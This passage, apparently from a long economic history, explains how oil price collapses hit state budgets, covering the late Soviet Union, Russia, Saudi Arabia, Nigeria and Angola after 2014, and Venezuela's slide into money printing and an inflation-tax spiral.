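Output then began to fall again. Wells were yielding less, and by one estimate that Ermolaev cites, an extra barrel in the mid-1980s cost $15 to produce and sold for $14. Oil & Gas Journal's *Soviet Oil Export Volume, Revenues Slide* (1991) reported that crude exports fell by 15% in 1990, from 2.55 to 2.17 million barrels a day, and that the Soviet Union ran a record trade deficit and paid its foreign suppliers late. World prices rose in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait, but the Soviet Union had less oil to sell. Some accounts, including *Oil, Not Reagan, Ended Cold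 War* (2004), therefore attribute the collapse to falling production. Falling production explains the late crisis better than the oil price, which had been low since 1986.

### The campaign against drinking

In May 1985, two months after taking office, Gorbachev began a campaign against alcohol. The authorities shut distilleries, destroyed vineyards and converted breweries to make soft drinks. People lived longer and committed fewer drink-related crimes. But vodka cost little to make and carried a heavy tax. *Evaluation of Economic Performance under Gorbachev* (Tabata, 1989) estimates that alcohol taxes supplied almost a tenth of all state revenue in 1984.

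The historian Chris Miller argued in The Moscow Times' *Russia Blames Oil Prices, Ignores Real Problems* that the alcohol campaign cost the budget about as much as lower oil prices did. At the time, the Soviet economist Otto Latsis counted in *Economic Reform in USSR* around 40 billion rubles lost over three years from cheaper oil and fewer consumer imports, and nearly as much from the campaign. The table compares the main estimates.

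| Loss to the state | Billion rubles | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits from all foreign trade | 11 | 1987 compared with 1985 | CIA |
| Profits from all foreign trade | 5 | 1986 compared with 1985 | Tabata |
| Oil price and fewer consumer imports | about 13 a year | total over three years | Latsis |
| Oil export revenue | about 15 | mid-1980s | Miller |
| Taxes on alcohol | 9 | 1986 compared with 1984 | Tabata |
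| Taxes on alcohol | more than 12 a year | total over three years | Gorbachev |
| Taxes on alcohol | about 15 | first year of the campaign | Miller |

Miller's figures are at the top of the range. He wrote that liquor sales fell by 80% in the campaign's first year, but Tabata estimated that spending on alcohol in state shops fell by a quarter between 1984 and 1986. Tabata also worked from incomplete statistics, because the Soviet government published no direct figures. Still, when both figures come from the same author, the lost vodka tax is close to or larger than the lost trade income, so the oil price was not the main cause of the budget shortfall.

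The anti-alcohol campaign cost the state vodka taxes, but only in rubles, which it could print. The fall in the oil price also cost it the hard currency it needed for imports such as Canadian wheat. So the campaign helps explain the budget deficit but does little to explain why the country ran out of money for imports. The two losses also made each other worse. People who could not buy vodka still had the rubles they would have spent on it, and the government had less hard currency to buy foreign goods that might have drawn those rubles into state shops. Many people paid home distillers instead. Police arrested 390,000 people for making moonshine in the first ten or eleven months of 1987, up from fewer than 70,000 in 1985, and sugar began to disappear from the shops.

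### Subsidies, printed money and empty shops

The CIA estimated that the Soviet budget deficit rose from 11 billion rubles in 1984 to 64 billion in 1987, or from 1.4% to 7.4% of national output. Even without the loss of trade profits and alcohol taxes, the 1987 deficit would have been about 44 billion rubles, using the CIA's estimate for trade and Tabata's for alcohol. Using Miller's estimates, it would have been about 34 billion, three times the 1984 deficit.

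Total revenue, excluding loans, still grew because higher taxes on state enterprises' profits made up for the losses. But it rose by less than 5 billion rubles over 1986 and 1987, compared with 16 billion in 1984 alone. Spending rose by a record 30 billion rubles in 1986 and another 15 billion in 1987. Gorbachev had pushed through a 10% increase in budget investment for 1986 despite his planners' doubts. Defence spending rose by about 3 billion rubles a year, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident added 2 billion a year.

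Food subsidies were the largest burden. In 1983 the state had raised the prices it paid to farms but left most shop prices alone, and it paid the difference. A Soviet official put the cost at 24 billion rubles in 1980 and 58 billion in 1986. By 1990, according to IMF calculations cited by Miller, consumer price subsidies had reached 15% of national output. The CIA calculated that ending food subsidies alone would have balanced the budget. Soviet leaders could see the risk of raising food prices, because Polish workers had forced their government to withdraw increases in 1976 and were protesting against new ones in 1988. Announcing a gradual increase would have led to hoarding, and an overnight increase might have caused riots.

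The government relied on monetary financing. Of the 64 billion rubles it needed in 1987, it raised 2 billion by selling bonds and borrowed the rest from the State Bank. The bank matched 24 billion of that loan with new household savings and created most of the remainder. Many households saved because they could find nothing they wanted to buy. Because official prices were fixed, the extra money mostly led to queues and rationing. About half of 327 recent emigrants interviewed in late 1987 said that butter and sugar had been rationed where they lived. In Moscow's farm markets, where sellers could set their own prices, meat cost 18% more in September 1987 than two years earlier.

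A law passed in 1987 then gave state enterprises more control over their profits and wages. Managers could raise pay without making more goods, and had little reason not to. By early 1989 wages were growing twice as fast as productivity, according to official figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Balance of Trade Worsens*. The law made the shortages worse when the government could least afford to fill the shops with imports. It did not start the deficit, which had reached 64 billion rubles before the law took effect in January 1988.

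### Blocked reform and unpaid taxes

Miller developed his case against the oil explanation in a later book, *The Struggle to Save the Soviet Economy* (2016). He argued that Gorbachev understood many of the country's economic problems but could not overcome the farm, energy and military-industrial lobbies, which could block reforms and took large sums from the budget. Gorbachev bought their consent with more investment and subsidies, which widened the deficit. The CIA's review of his options in 1988 fits this account. It found that almost every effective measure would hurt ordinary consumers or a powerful interest group. The exceptions were selling more alcohol and importing more consumer goods.

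Gaidar and Miller disagree partly about where to begin the explanation. Gaidar also said that leaders were afraid to cut the arms industry, but he treated their fear as a fixed limit and the oil price as what changed. Miller treated the oil price as one setback among several and asked why the state could not adjust to it. Indonesia, whose budget depended far more on oil, adjusted to the same price fall. That supports Miller, although Suharto's government did not have to deal with an entire economy built on artificial prices.

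In *Collapse* (2021), the historian Vladislav Zubok put more weight on Gorbachev. In his account, the Soviet Union was in trouble but might have survived under another leader. Gorbachev loosened control over money and wages before he had reformed prices, and then weakened the Communist Party, which had held the state together. Competitive elections in 1989 and 1990 produced parliaments in the republics that could claim to speak for voters, whereas Gorbachev had never won a popular vote.

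Those parliaments soon took control of tax revenue. In December 1990 the Russian parliament, led by supporters of Gorbachev's rival Boris Yeltsin, voted to pass on only a small part of what the central government wanted for 1991. Russia was by far the largest contributor to the central budget, which still had to cover the army, the foreign debt and many subsidies. The central government lost this income because another government withheld it, and a recovery in the oil price would not have settled that dispute.

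The central government also added to its own costs. It raised the prices it paid to farms in autumn 1990 and industrial wholesale prices in January 1991 but held retail prices down, so subsidies grew again (Sinelnikov, *The State of Public Finance, Fiscal Policy, and the Budget in Russia*). It tried to make up the money with a sales tax and a payroll tax. By the time it raised retail prices in April 1991, it had little authority left to defend the decision.

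Nationalism also had causes other than the economy. Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians had never accepted the Soviet annexation of 1940 and would have wanted independence whatever the price of oil. Armenians and Azerbaijanis began fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh in 1988. Empty shops made it easier for leaders in other republics to argue that they would do better alone. In December 1991 about 90% of voters in Ukraine chose independence, including majorities in regions with large Russian populations. The economic crisis probably influenced that vote more than it influenced Lithuania's push for independence.

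Gaidar's claim about the use of force is also only partly right. Gorbachev told the United Nations in December 1988 that every nation should be free to choose its own system, and he announced large troop cuts. The banks did not turn him down until the following year, so he began to renounce force while he could still borrow, which suggests conviction as well as need. His dependence on credit did make it harder to return to force. In 1990 West Germany guaranteed a loan of 5 billion marks while negotiating for Soviet consent to German unification, and later promised about three times as much, mainly to bring Soviet troops home. A crackdown would have put such money at risk. But the West never came close to lending $100 billion, and Gorbachev did not return to large-scale force when the money failed to arrive.

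### The claim that Washington and Riyadh planned it

Some accounts say President Ronald Reagan's administration arranged the oil price collapse to bankrupt the Soviet Union. Peter Schweizer's book *Victory* made this case, relying mainly on interviews with Reagan's national security staff, according to The Moscow Times' *Did Reagan Plot the End of The Cold War?*. American Heritage listed Saudi help in driving down the oil price as one part of a secret offensive that also included support for the Polish opposition and Afghan fighters. UPI (2003) traced the strategy to White House plans from 1982 and said the Saudis played a crucial part.

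The Texas Observer (1992) gave a similar account but said the motive was to help the American economy. It reported that a US Treasury study in early 1983 had found that the United States would benefit if the oil price fell from $33 to $20 a barrel, and that the administration then persuaded Saudi Arabia to pump more. When American oil producers complained in 1986, officials publicly expressed concern about low prices while defending the free market. The magazine took this to be a cover story.

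The American and Saudi governments worked together against Soviet allies. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S.-Saudi Love Affair Predates Bush* described how CIA director William Casey looked to the Saudis for money and arms, and the Saudis had their own reasons for helping. American officials may well have told the Saudis that they wanted cheaper oil, but it is much harder to show that this changed what the Saudis did. By 1985 the Saudis had lost so much in sales and revenue that they had good reason to raise output regardless of the Soviet Union. Kang's argument that the kingdom wanted American arms and protection allows for some American influence, but it does not establish a joint plan to ruin the Soviet Union.

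The price collapse also both helped and hurt the United States. Victor McFarland, writing in the volume edited by Basosi and colleagues, points out that the country was one of the world's largest oil producers as well as its largest consumer. Cheap oil caused a crisis in the producing states of the south and west and made the country more dependent on imports. Vice President George Bush, a Texan, went to Saudi Arabia in April 1986 and spoke of the need for stable prices. His visit doesn't rule out a plan, since it could have been theatre, but much of the evidence for one comes from former officials who would like some credit for a victory. A Treasury study shows only that the government knew it might gain. In September 1986, the CIA's *Implications of the Decline in Soviet Hard Currency Earnings* (1986) still treated the future oil price as a major unknown. The claim of an agreement remains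 unproven, and the price collapse can be explained without it.

### How much the oil price explains

Lost oil income alone does not explain the Soviet collapse, because the Soviet budget was less exposed to it than the budgets of many other exporters. Between 1985 and 1987, Soviet profits from foreign trade fell by an amount equal to 3% of total state revenue. Saudi Arabia lost 43% of its revenue in 1986 alone and kept its monarchy. Cuba depended on cheap Soviet oil and other aid, and its economy shrank by about a third after the Soviet collapse, but its communist government survived. The Soviet Union was not a rentier state in the way the Gulf monarchies were, since most of its budget came from taxes on its own enterprises and on goods sold in its shops. It needed oil mainly for hard currency.

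Rent estimates can greatly overstate the budget's dependence on oil and gas, because they value all the oil and gas at world prices even though about 70% of the oil stayed in the country. Ermolaev cites one estimate that puts Soviet oil and gas rent at $270 billion at its peak in 1980-81 and below $100 billion from 1986. Soviet factories received most of that rent as fuel priced at a tiny fraction of the world price. When the world price fell, much of the lost rent was money that the state had never collected.

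It is harder to tell whether the price fall only hastened a collapse that was coming anyway. Growth had been slowing since the 1970s, farms needed ever larger subsidies, and new oil was becoming more expensive to extract. But a poor and stagnant state can last a long time, and Zubok does not think the Soviet Union had to end the way it did. Ermolaev thinks social science has no method for measuring how much each cause contributed.

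The evidence best fits a more limited claim, that the loss of oil income took away the money that could have covered the government's mistakes. At the old oil price, Gorbachev could have run the same campaign against vodka and allowed the same wage increases while using hard currency to import clothes and shoes. Selling them at three or four times their cost would have taken rubles out of circulation and returned them to the budget. Banks would have kept lending for longer. This might have given him several years to correct the mistakes, as high prices had given his predecessors, or it might have let him put off reform as they had. At the lower price, with vodka tax revenue also shrinking, the government had to cover the cost of its mistakes by printing money, leaving foreign suppliers unpaid and asking Western governments for credit. Those governments objected when it sent troops into the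 republics that wanted to leave.

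## Savings and devaluation after the 2014 oil price collapse

Oil prices fell by about 70% between mid-2014 and early 2016. Russia still relied on oil for much of its budget, but unlike the late Soviet government it had large savings, little public debt and a currency that could fall. It went through two years of recession, with no threat to the regime. Saudi Arabia kept its exchange rate fixed and spent almost $200 billion of its reserves. Nigeria and Angola also tried to hold up their currencies, but they had far smaller reserves, and their importers ran short of dollars.

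### Shale oil and OPEC's decision

Oil had sold for around $105 a barrel for four years, according to Baffes, Kose and colleagues (2015). At that price, American companies could profitably extract oil from shale, a dense rock that they drill sideways and crack open with high-pressure fluid. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2018) reports that shale supplied less than 6% of the world's oil but nearly half of the growth in output between 2010 and 2014. Forecasters kept underestimating shale production. The International Energy Agency, for example, raised its forecast for American production in 66 of 72 updates. Fighting in Libya and sanctions on Iran held back other supplies, which hid the growing glut until 2014.

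At OPEC's meeting in Vienna on 27 November 2014, Saudi Arabia blocked the output cut that poorer members wanted, and Brent crude fell by more than $6 that day to $71.25, according to The Moscow Times' *OPEC Says No Output Cuts; Oil Price Nosedives* (2014). The price had already dropped by about a third since June, so the decision deepened an existing collapse. In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia had supported the price for years before giving up. This time it refused from the start, and from March 2015 it pumped more than 10 million barrels a day, as Platts' *OPEC Pumps 31.17 Million Barrels of Crude Oil Per Day in November* (2015) reported.

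The World Bank used a statistical model to separate the effects of supply and demand on the oil price. Metal prices and factory output tend to fall along with the oil price when the world economy weakens, but not when extra oil supply lowers the price. The Bank estimated that supply accounted for about 60% of the drop up to early 2015 and about 40% of the second drop, from mid-2015 to early 2016, when growth was slowing in China and elsewhere.

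The cause of the price collapse affected how long finance ministers could expect the damage to last. *Adding Fuel to the Fire* (Wheeler, Baffes and colleagues, 2020) compared six earlier price plunges. Within three years, energy exporters had made up the output they lost in plunges caused by weak demand, but less than a third of what they lost in plunges caused by extra supply. The average break-even price for shale companies also fell from over $70 a barrel in 2012 to under $50 in 2016–17, so any recovery in the oil price would bring more shale oil to market. It was therefore unwise for a government to spend its savings while waiting for oil to return to $100.

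### What happens to a budget when the currency halves

Suppose the oil price halves for a government that had been earning $60 billion a year from oil. When the price falls, a dollar costs one unit of local money. The government also collects 40 billion units a year in taxes. It spends 90 billion units at home, including 60 billion on wages and pensions, and another $10 billion on foreign debt and imported medicine.

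| Billions of local units | Before | Oil price halves | Currency also halves | Wages and pensions then rise by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil revenue | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Taxes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Spending at home | 90 | 90 | 90 | 108 |
| Spending in dollars | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Fiscal gap | 0 | 30 | 10 | 28 |

When the currency loses half its value, a dollar costs two units, and the remaining $30 billion of oil revenue is worth 60 billion units, exactly as much as before. The dollar bills double too, which leaves a gap of 10. In general:

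fiscal gap = spending at home − taxes + exchange rate × (dollar spending − dollar revenue)

The exchange rate here is the number of local units per dollar.

Households pay for most of this improvement. If imports make up 30% of what a family buys and their prices double, its cost of living rises by 30%, and an unchanged salary buys 23% less. If the government raises wages and pensions by 30% to compensate, the gap returns to 28, almost where it started. Tax receipts would probably rise with prices too, and if they also rose by 30%, the gap would be 16. *Oil Exporters Learn to Live with Cheaper Oil* (Sommer, Treviño and Hickey, 2016) makes the same point about Central Asian exporters, whose budgets would keep the gains from devaluation only if public wages did not rise with the dollar.

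Devaluation also makes foreign savings last longer. A $40 billion fund that would last sixteen months at the old exchange rate lasts eight years after the currency halves in value, because a budget gap of 10 billion units then costs only $5 billion a year. Even if wages catch up and the gap is 28 billion units, the fund lasts nearly three years, because each dollar pays for twice as many units of salary.

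A weaker currency does less for an oil exporter's trade. Behar and Fouejieu (2016), in *External Adjustment in Oil Exporters*, point out that these countries sell their oil in dollars and usually pump as much as they can, so devaluation doesn't increase their oil sales. If a country makes few other goods, its people also have little to buy in place of imports. Across 24 oil exporters from 1986 to 2014, a 1% fall in the currency improved the current account (roughly, what a country earns abroad minus what it pays) by about 0.05% of GDP at most, and many of their estimates showed no effect. In the 15 most oil-dependent countries, cuts in government spending improved the current account by slightly more than the amount cut. Indonesia's 1986 devaluation helped its trade more because the country could also export plywood and textiles.

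### Russia lets the rouble fall

Russia's central bank first tried to slow the rouble's decline by selling dollars, and its reserves fell from about $510 billion to $386 billion during 2014. In November it let the currency float. The rouble kept falling, and in mid-December the bank raised its interest rate from 10.5% to 17% overnight to stop a panic.

The IMF's *Russian Federation 2017 Article IV Consultation* (2017) reports that the average oil price fell from $96.20 a barrel in 2014 to $50.80 in 2015, while the dollar rose from 38.4 roubles to 60.9. The price of a barrel therefore fell by 16% in roubles, from 3,694 to 3,094, compared with 47% in dollars. Consumer prices rose by 15.5% in 2015, so the roubles from a barrel bought about 27% less than a year earlier. Federal oil and gas revenue fell by about a fifth, somewhat more than the rouble oil price, because Russian oil taxes took a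 larger share when prices were high. Total public revenue fell only from 33.8% to 31.8% of GDP.

The government covered much of the remaining gap from its Reserve Fund, which it had filled with oil revenue in better years. The fund shrank from about $88 billion at the start of 2015 to $16 billion two years later. IMF staff in Moscow noted that the weaker rouble slowed this decline, since each dollar from the fund covered more rouble spending. The country's total reserves barely changed over those two years. The finance ministry had sold the fund's dollars to the central bank, which kept them and paid with new roubles. This resembled monetary financing, but commercial banks used much of the new money to repay their loans from the central bank, which limited the effect on prices.

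The IMF advised Russia to borrow more and keep more of the fund for emergencies, according to BOFIT's *IMF emphasises fiscal policy and banking sector reform* (2016). The government instead emptied the fund by the end of 2017.

Ordinary Russians suffered a large fall in living standards. Import volumes fell by a quarter in 2015. In February 2016 the government raised pensions by 4%, although prices had risen 12.9% over the previous year. The government met little protest. When it announced in 2018 that it would raise the pension age, people demonstrated across the country and President Vladimir Putin's approval rating fell sharply. A loss through inflation may have been easier to impose because no single law caused it. But Putin was also unusually popular in 2015, after the annexation of Crimea, which gave him more freedom to impose losses than most leaders have.

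Western sanctions over Ukraine added to the oil shock by cutting Russian banks and companies off from much of their foreign borrowing, which helped push down the rouble and deepen the recession. GDP fell by 2.8% in 2015 and 0.2% in 2016. The IMF considered this a mild result and credited the floating currency, support for the banks, tight limits on public pay and Russia's existing savings. It also found that most Russian exporters outside oil, gas and metals gained little from the weaker rouble.

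### Saudi Arabia keeps its exchange rate

Saudi Arabia had fixed the riyal at 3.75 to the dollar in 1986 and kept it there, so when the dollar price of oil halved, the riyal price halved too. Devaluation would have helped the budget, since the government earned most of its revenue in dollars. But it would also have raised prices for Saudi households, which bought mostly imported goods, and the country had few exports besides oil that a cheaper riyal could help. Abandoning a rate that had held for almost thirty years might also have led people to rush their money abroad.

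Saudi Arabia's government first responded by spending more. King Salman took the throne in January 2015 and gave state employees a bonus of two months' salary. In March the kingdom went to war in Yemen. The budget deficit rose from about 3% of GDP in 2014 to about 16% in 2015. The central bank's foreign reserves fell from $732 billion at the end of 2014 to $536 billion two years later. At that pace the rest would have lasted another five and a half years.

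As in the 1980s, much of the first spending cut fell on construction. The government paid its contractors late, and foreign workers at two of the largest firms, Saudi Binladin and Saudi Oger, went without wages for months. Some set fire to company buses in Mecca. In 2016 the government set aside about 100 billion riyals ($27 billion) to pay these overdue bills. It also sold its first big international bond, for $17.5 billion. Lenders bought it readily because the government still had several hundred billion dollars in reserve.

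Saudi citizens lost less, and the government reversed some of their losses. At the end of 2015 it raised petrol prices by 50% or more. In September 2016 it cut ministers' salaries and suspended many public employees' bonuses and allowances, but it restored the allowances seven months later. In January 2018 it introduced a 5% value-added tax and raised petrol prices again. Within days the king ordered an extra 1,000 riyals a month for state employees. The state did begin to tax consumption, which it had avoided through the much longer slump after 1986, but its reserves let it do this slowly and pay people to accept it.

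### Nigeria and Angola run short of dollars

Nigeria had only about $34 billion in reserves at the end of 2014. It devalued a little, then held the naira at just under 200 to the dollar from early 2015 until June 2016. President Muhammadu Buhari, who took office in May 2015, opposed a further devaluation because it would raise prices for the poor. The central bank rationed dollars and refused them to importers of 41 kinds of goods, including rice and toothpicks. Factories ran out of materials. Foreign airlines could not convert their naira ticket revenue into dollars, and two stopped flying to the country.

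By the spring of 2016 a dollar cost about 350 naira on the black market. Anyone who could buy dollars at the official rate of 199 naira could resell them for much more. Nigeria's government gave up that difference on every oil dollar it sold at the official rate, while many state governments were months behind on salaries. Venezuela ran a similar system with a far wider gap between the two rates.

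In June 2016 Nigeria let the naira fall, and by the end of the year the official rate was about 305 to the dollar. Inflation averaged about 16% that year, slightly more than Russia's in 2015. Defending the naira for so long had not spared people the price rises, because many traders had already been paying the black-market rate. The economy shrank by 1.6%, the first yearly fall in more than two decades. The currency policy contributed to this, but so did militants in the Niger Delta, who bombed pipelines through much of 2016 and cut oil exports heavily when oil prices were already low.

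Angola went through much the same, but with a longer delay. It let the kwanza slip to 166 to the dollar by April 2016 and held it there until January 2018, while the black-market rate was more than twice as high. Yearly inflation passed 40% at the end of 2016. Its reserves fell from about $32 billion at the end of 2013 to about $18 billion four years later. The government asked the IMF for a loan in 2016, withdrew the request within months, and agreed to a $3.7 billion loan in December 2018.

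The table compares Nigeria with Russia and Saudi Arabia. Russia's figures are from the IMF, while those for the other two are rounded from official and IMF figures. The same world oil price is used for all three.

| | Russia | Saudi Arabia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | floating from November 2014 | fixed | defended until June 2016 |
| Local value of a barrel, 2015 against 2014 | −16% | −47% | −36% |
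| Budget balance, 2014 (% of GDP) | −1.1 | −3 | −2 |
| Budget balance, 2016 (% of GDP) | −3.7 | −17 | −4 |
| Reserves, end of 2013 ($ billion) | 510 | 726 | 43 |
| Reserves, end of 2016 ($ billion) | 378 | 536 | 27 |
| Highest yearly inflation, 2014–16 | 15.5% | under 4% | 16% |
| Growth in 2016 | −0.2% | 1.7% | −1.6% |

Nigeria's and Russia's deficits were similar as a share of GDP, but Nigeria's was much larger relative to revenue because its government collected so little. Nigeria's public revenue fell from around 11% of GDP in 2014 to less than 6% in 2016, so a deficit of 4% of GDP equaled more than two thirds of revenue. In Russia the deficit was about a ninth of revenue.

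### Why some exporters lost more growth than others

Three or four countries are too few to tell whether the currency, the savings or something else made the difference. In *A Crude Shock*, Grigoli, Herman and Swiston (2017) studied 26 countries whose oil exports exceeded 8% of GDP in 2013. They compared each country's actual 2016 GDP with what IMF staff had forecast in autumn 2014, before most of the price fall. On average, GDP was about 8% below forecast. Algeria, Kuwait and Norway came close to their forecasts, while Chad, Venezuela, Brunei, the Republic of Congo and Nigeria fell more than 15% short.

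They then looked for conditions in 2013 that predicted the shortfall, and found five. They used conditions from before the shock because governments in the worst trouble tend to take the strongest measures, which can make good measures look useless. Each comparison in the table except the first is between a country a quarter of the way up the ranking and one three quarters of the way up.

| Condition in 2013 | Comparison | Difference in 2016 GDP (percentage points) |
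|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | floating against fixed | almost 6 |
| Past inflation | steady against volatile | 1.9 |
| Exports other than oil | 17.8% against 7.7% of GDP | 1.5 |
| Reserves | 197% against 83% of the IMF's adequacy measure | 0.8 |
| Government's net position | savings worth 154% of revenue against debt worth 102% | 0.5 |

Together these conditions explain 58% of the differences between the 26 countries, and 42% when the sample includes 16 more exporters, most of them less dependent on oil. Oil's share of exports, public revenue or the economy made no detectable difference. Grigoli and colleagues concluded that policy before the shock mattered more than how much oil a country had.

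This is useful evidence against the idea that dependence alone decides how badly an economy suffers. But every country in the main sample was a large oil exporter, so the study can compare Kuwait with Colombia but cannot show that a country living on oil is as safe as one that sells none. The estimate is also imprecise. For countries with oil revenue larger by 10% of GDP, the margin of error runs from about 2 percentage points worse to nearly 3 points better. The five selected conditions would probably also explain less than 58% of the differences in any future shock, because they were chosen from so many candidates using only 26 countries.

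The study left out some of the countries in the worst trouble. Libya and Syria lacked data. The main sample also excluded Yemen and South Sudan, which were at war, and Iran and Iraq, where oil output had risen unexpectedly. Adding these four back did not change the main results. Real GDP values oil at constant prices, so a country that pumps more can grow even as its revenue collapses. That was a good reason to leave out Iraq, but the sample kept Saudi Arabia, which also raised its output. A check on growth outside the oil industry gave broadly similar results, so higher oil output probably does not explain the main finding.

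The measure stops in 2016 and covers only growth, which is a larger problem for judging governments. Algeria, whose 1986 austerity had ended in riots, entered this collapse with reserves of more than $190 billion. It came close to its growth forecast but spent about $80 billion of those reserves in three years. Brunei also had large savings, but it fell more than 15% short of its forecast.

The World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2018) also examined budgets after the same collapse and found that deficits grew more in developing countries that relied more heavily on oil revenue, and less in those with flexible currencies. Government debt rose by an average of 11.4% of GDP, compared with 0.9% in earlier price falls. A country's oil share can therefore be a good predictor of how much its deficit will grow, even if it is a poor predictor of how much its economy will shrink.

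On growth, the World Bank agreed that exporters with floating currencies, large savings and more varied economies did better. Its support is only partly independent, because it cited Grigoli and colleagues on the benefits of large reserves and stable inflation. The World Bank also named Qatar among the countries that recovered quickly, while Grigoli and colleagues' study gave it the sixth-largest shortfall. Both could be true if Qatar kept growing, but much more slowly than forecast.

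Most of the developing oil exporters the World Bank studied cut energy subsidies between mid-2014 and the end of 2016. Tax reform went more slowly. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates introduced a value-added tax, but plans for one stalled in Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar. Russia scaled back its privatisations once the pressure on its budget eased. When prices collapsed again during the pandemic in 2020, exporters had less left to spend, as Wheeler and colleagues warned at the time. That July, Saudi Arabia tripled its value-added tax to 15%. It had just ended the monthly payments meant to offset the original 5% tax.

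## Money printing and Venezuela's fiscal breakdown

When oil prices collapsed in 2014, Venezuela had almost no savings, large foreign debts and an exchange rate it refused to give up. Within three years, its government had few ways to fund itself other than printing money and leaving bills unpaid. Income per person fell by 73% between 2013 and 2020, which the Economics Observatory ranks as the largest decline ever outside war, revolution or the collapse of a state. Nicolás Maduro, president since 2013, still stayed in power until American forces seized him in January 2026.

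### Deficits at $100 a barrel

Hugo Chávez became president in 1999. At the end of 2002, staff of PDVSA, the state oil company, joined a strike to force him out, and he dismissed more than 20,000 of them. Krivoy (2018), in *Venezuela*, reports that the government chose their replacements for political loyalty. Oil prices then rose for most of a decade.

In 2005 two legal changes let Chávez spend much of this windfall outside the budget. PDVSA no longer had to sell all its dollars to the central bank. A new fund, Fonden, which the president controlled, could take the extra income when oil sold above the price assumed in the budget, and central bank reserves the government considered excessive. The 2012 budget assumed $50 a barrel when oil was selling for more than $100, so a large part of the oil income never went through parliament. Fonden received up to $110 billion and never published full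 accounts. PDVSA also paid directly for clinics, subsidised food shops and housing, which left it less to spend on wells.

In 2012, when Chávez ran for re-election, the break-even price was about $174. Subsidies alone cost more than 10% of GDP in some years, according to the Economics Observatory. Petrol was nearly free, and smugglers took an estimated 100,000 barrels of it a day to Colombia and Brazil. *Siete claves para entender la deuda de $237.544 millones* (Maracara, 2026) puts public debt at about $20 billion in 1999 and $119 billion in 2013.

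Some of that debt paid for Venezuelans to move their savings abroad. Krivoy explains that between 2003 and 2012 the government and PDVSA sold $52 billion of dollar bonds for bolivars, the local currency. Savers bought the bonds at the official exchange rate and resold them on the international market for dollars. The sales propped up the bolivar for a while, but they left the state owing dollars when it had received only bolivars.

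China lent Venezuela about $60 billion from 2007, to be repaid in oil. When the oil price fell, each payment took more barrels. Venezuela owed China $8.4 billion in payments for 2018, or about 428,000 barrels a day at that year's prices. At $100 a barrel, 230,000 barrels a day would have been enough.

Venezuela's stabilization fund held less than $3 million when the crisis began, according to Asia Times. The central bank had about $22 billion in reserves at the end of 2014, most of it in gold, while Saudi Arabia had $732 billion. Inflation was already high before oil prices fell. Consumer prices rose by 56% in 2013, when oil still sold for about $100 a barrel.

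### Cutting imports to pay bondholders

Venezuelan oil sold for an average of $88 a barrel in 2014, $44 in 2015 and about $34 in 2016. In 2015 the country was about $40 billion short of hard currency. It cut imports by $10 billion and borrowed $9 billion from China. To cover the rest, it swapped gold for cash, drew on its account at the IMF, ran down its reserves and borrowed against Citgo, PDVSA's refining company in the United States. It also sold the debts that Jamaica and the Dominican Republic owed it for oil for less than their face value. It could use most of these sources only once, and China stopped making new loans that year.

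The government therefore made most of the later adjustment by cutting imports. Krivoy calculates that export income fell by 70% between 2014 and 2016 and imports by 75%. Imports fell further than export income because the government was still paying its bondholders about $10 billion a year. A default might have let creditors seize Citgo or the tankers that carried PDVSA's oil.

In September 2014 the economists Ricardo Hausmann and Miguel Ángel Santos asked in *Should Venezuela Default?* why the government was paying Wall Street first when it was already in arrears to importers, airlines and suppliers of medicine. The Economics Observatory thinks that paying bondholders first achieved nothing, since Venezuela defaulted anyway. After an earlier default, foreign suppliers might have demanded cash in advance, but the country would have had several billion dollars a year more for food and medicine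 while it still had some reserves.

Imports outside the oil industry fell from $1,450 a person in 2013 to $362 in 2016. Few local producers could fill the gap. The state had taken over more than a thousand companies since 1999, and most of them had closed or were producing far below their peak. Other companies could not get dollars for parts and materials. Price controls made the shortages worse by forcing some factories to sell goods such as rice and soap for less than they cost to make. Algeria's import cuts had also left factories without materials in the 1980s, but Venezuela's were much deeper.

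### Cheap dollars and PDVSA's loans from the central bank

An oil exporter can usually get more local currency for its dollars by devaluing. Venezuela's government gave up most of this gain by setting several official exchange rates and selling dollars at the lowest one to importers it favoured, some of them shell companies that immediately resold the dollars. By the end of 2016 a dollar cost 320 times as much on the black market as at the lowest official rate, according to Restuccia. If PDVSA sold $1 million at that official rate, it received bolivars worth about $3,000 on the black market.

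PDVSA still had to pay wages, taxes and local contractors in bolivars. From 2009 it borrowed bolivars from the central bank, which created new money to lend. Devaluation would have reduced the need for these loans, but it would also have raised official prices and ended a very profitable trade for people close to the government. Price increases had set off the Caracazo riots of 1989, which helped Chávez rise to power.

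The official exchange rate also hid the size of the public debt. In 2016, the debt Restuccia measured was 6.3% of GDP at the official rate and more than 600% at the black-market rate.

Krivoy, a former head of the central bank, reports that the monetary base (banknotes plus what banks hold at the central bank) grew by 64% in 2013, 108% in 2015, 249% in 2016 and 1,485% in 2017.

### The inflation-tax loop

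When a government prints money to buy goods, everyone who already holds money pays for them, because that money now buys less. Economists call this the inflation tax. The amount it raises depends on how much there is to tax, which is the real value of the money people are willing to hold.

Suppose a state spends 15 a month, measured in constant prices, and collects 10 in taxes. It prints money to cover the gap of 5. If people hold money worth 50 and output does not change, then:

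monthly inflation = gap ÷ (value of money held − gap)

That gives 5 ÷ 45, or 11%. People respond by spending their pay the day they receive it, or by buying dollars. If they keep only 20 in local money, the same gap produces inflation of 5 ÷ 15, or 33% a month. Prices also rise further while people are getting rid of their money.

Inflation then increases the gap, because people pay taxes some time after they earn the income or make the sale:

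real value of a late tax payment = tax due ÷ (1 + monthly inflation)^months of delay

With a delay of two months and monthly inflation of 11%, the 10 in taxes is worth only 8.1 when it arrives. The government has to print more to replace the missing 1.9, which raises inflation and reduces the value of the next tax payment. The table shows where this process settles if people keep holding the amount in the first column.

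| Value of money held | Monthly inflation if people pay taxes at once | Real taxes after a two-month delay | Gap to print | Monthly inflation with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 7.1 | 7.9 | 19% |
| 30 | 20% | 4.0 | 11.0 | 58% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.9 | 14.1 | 241% |

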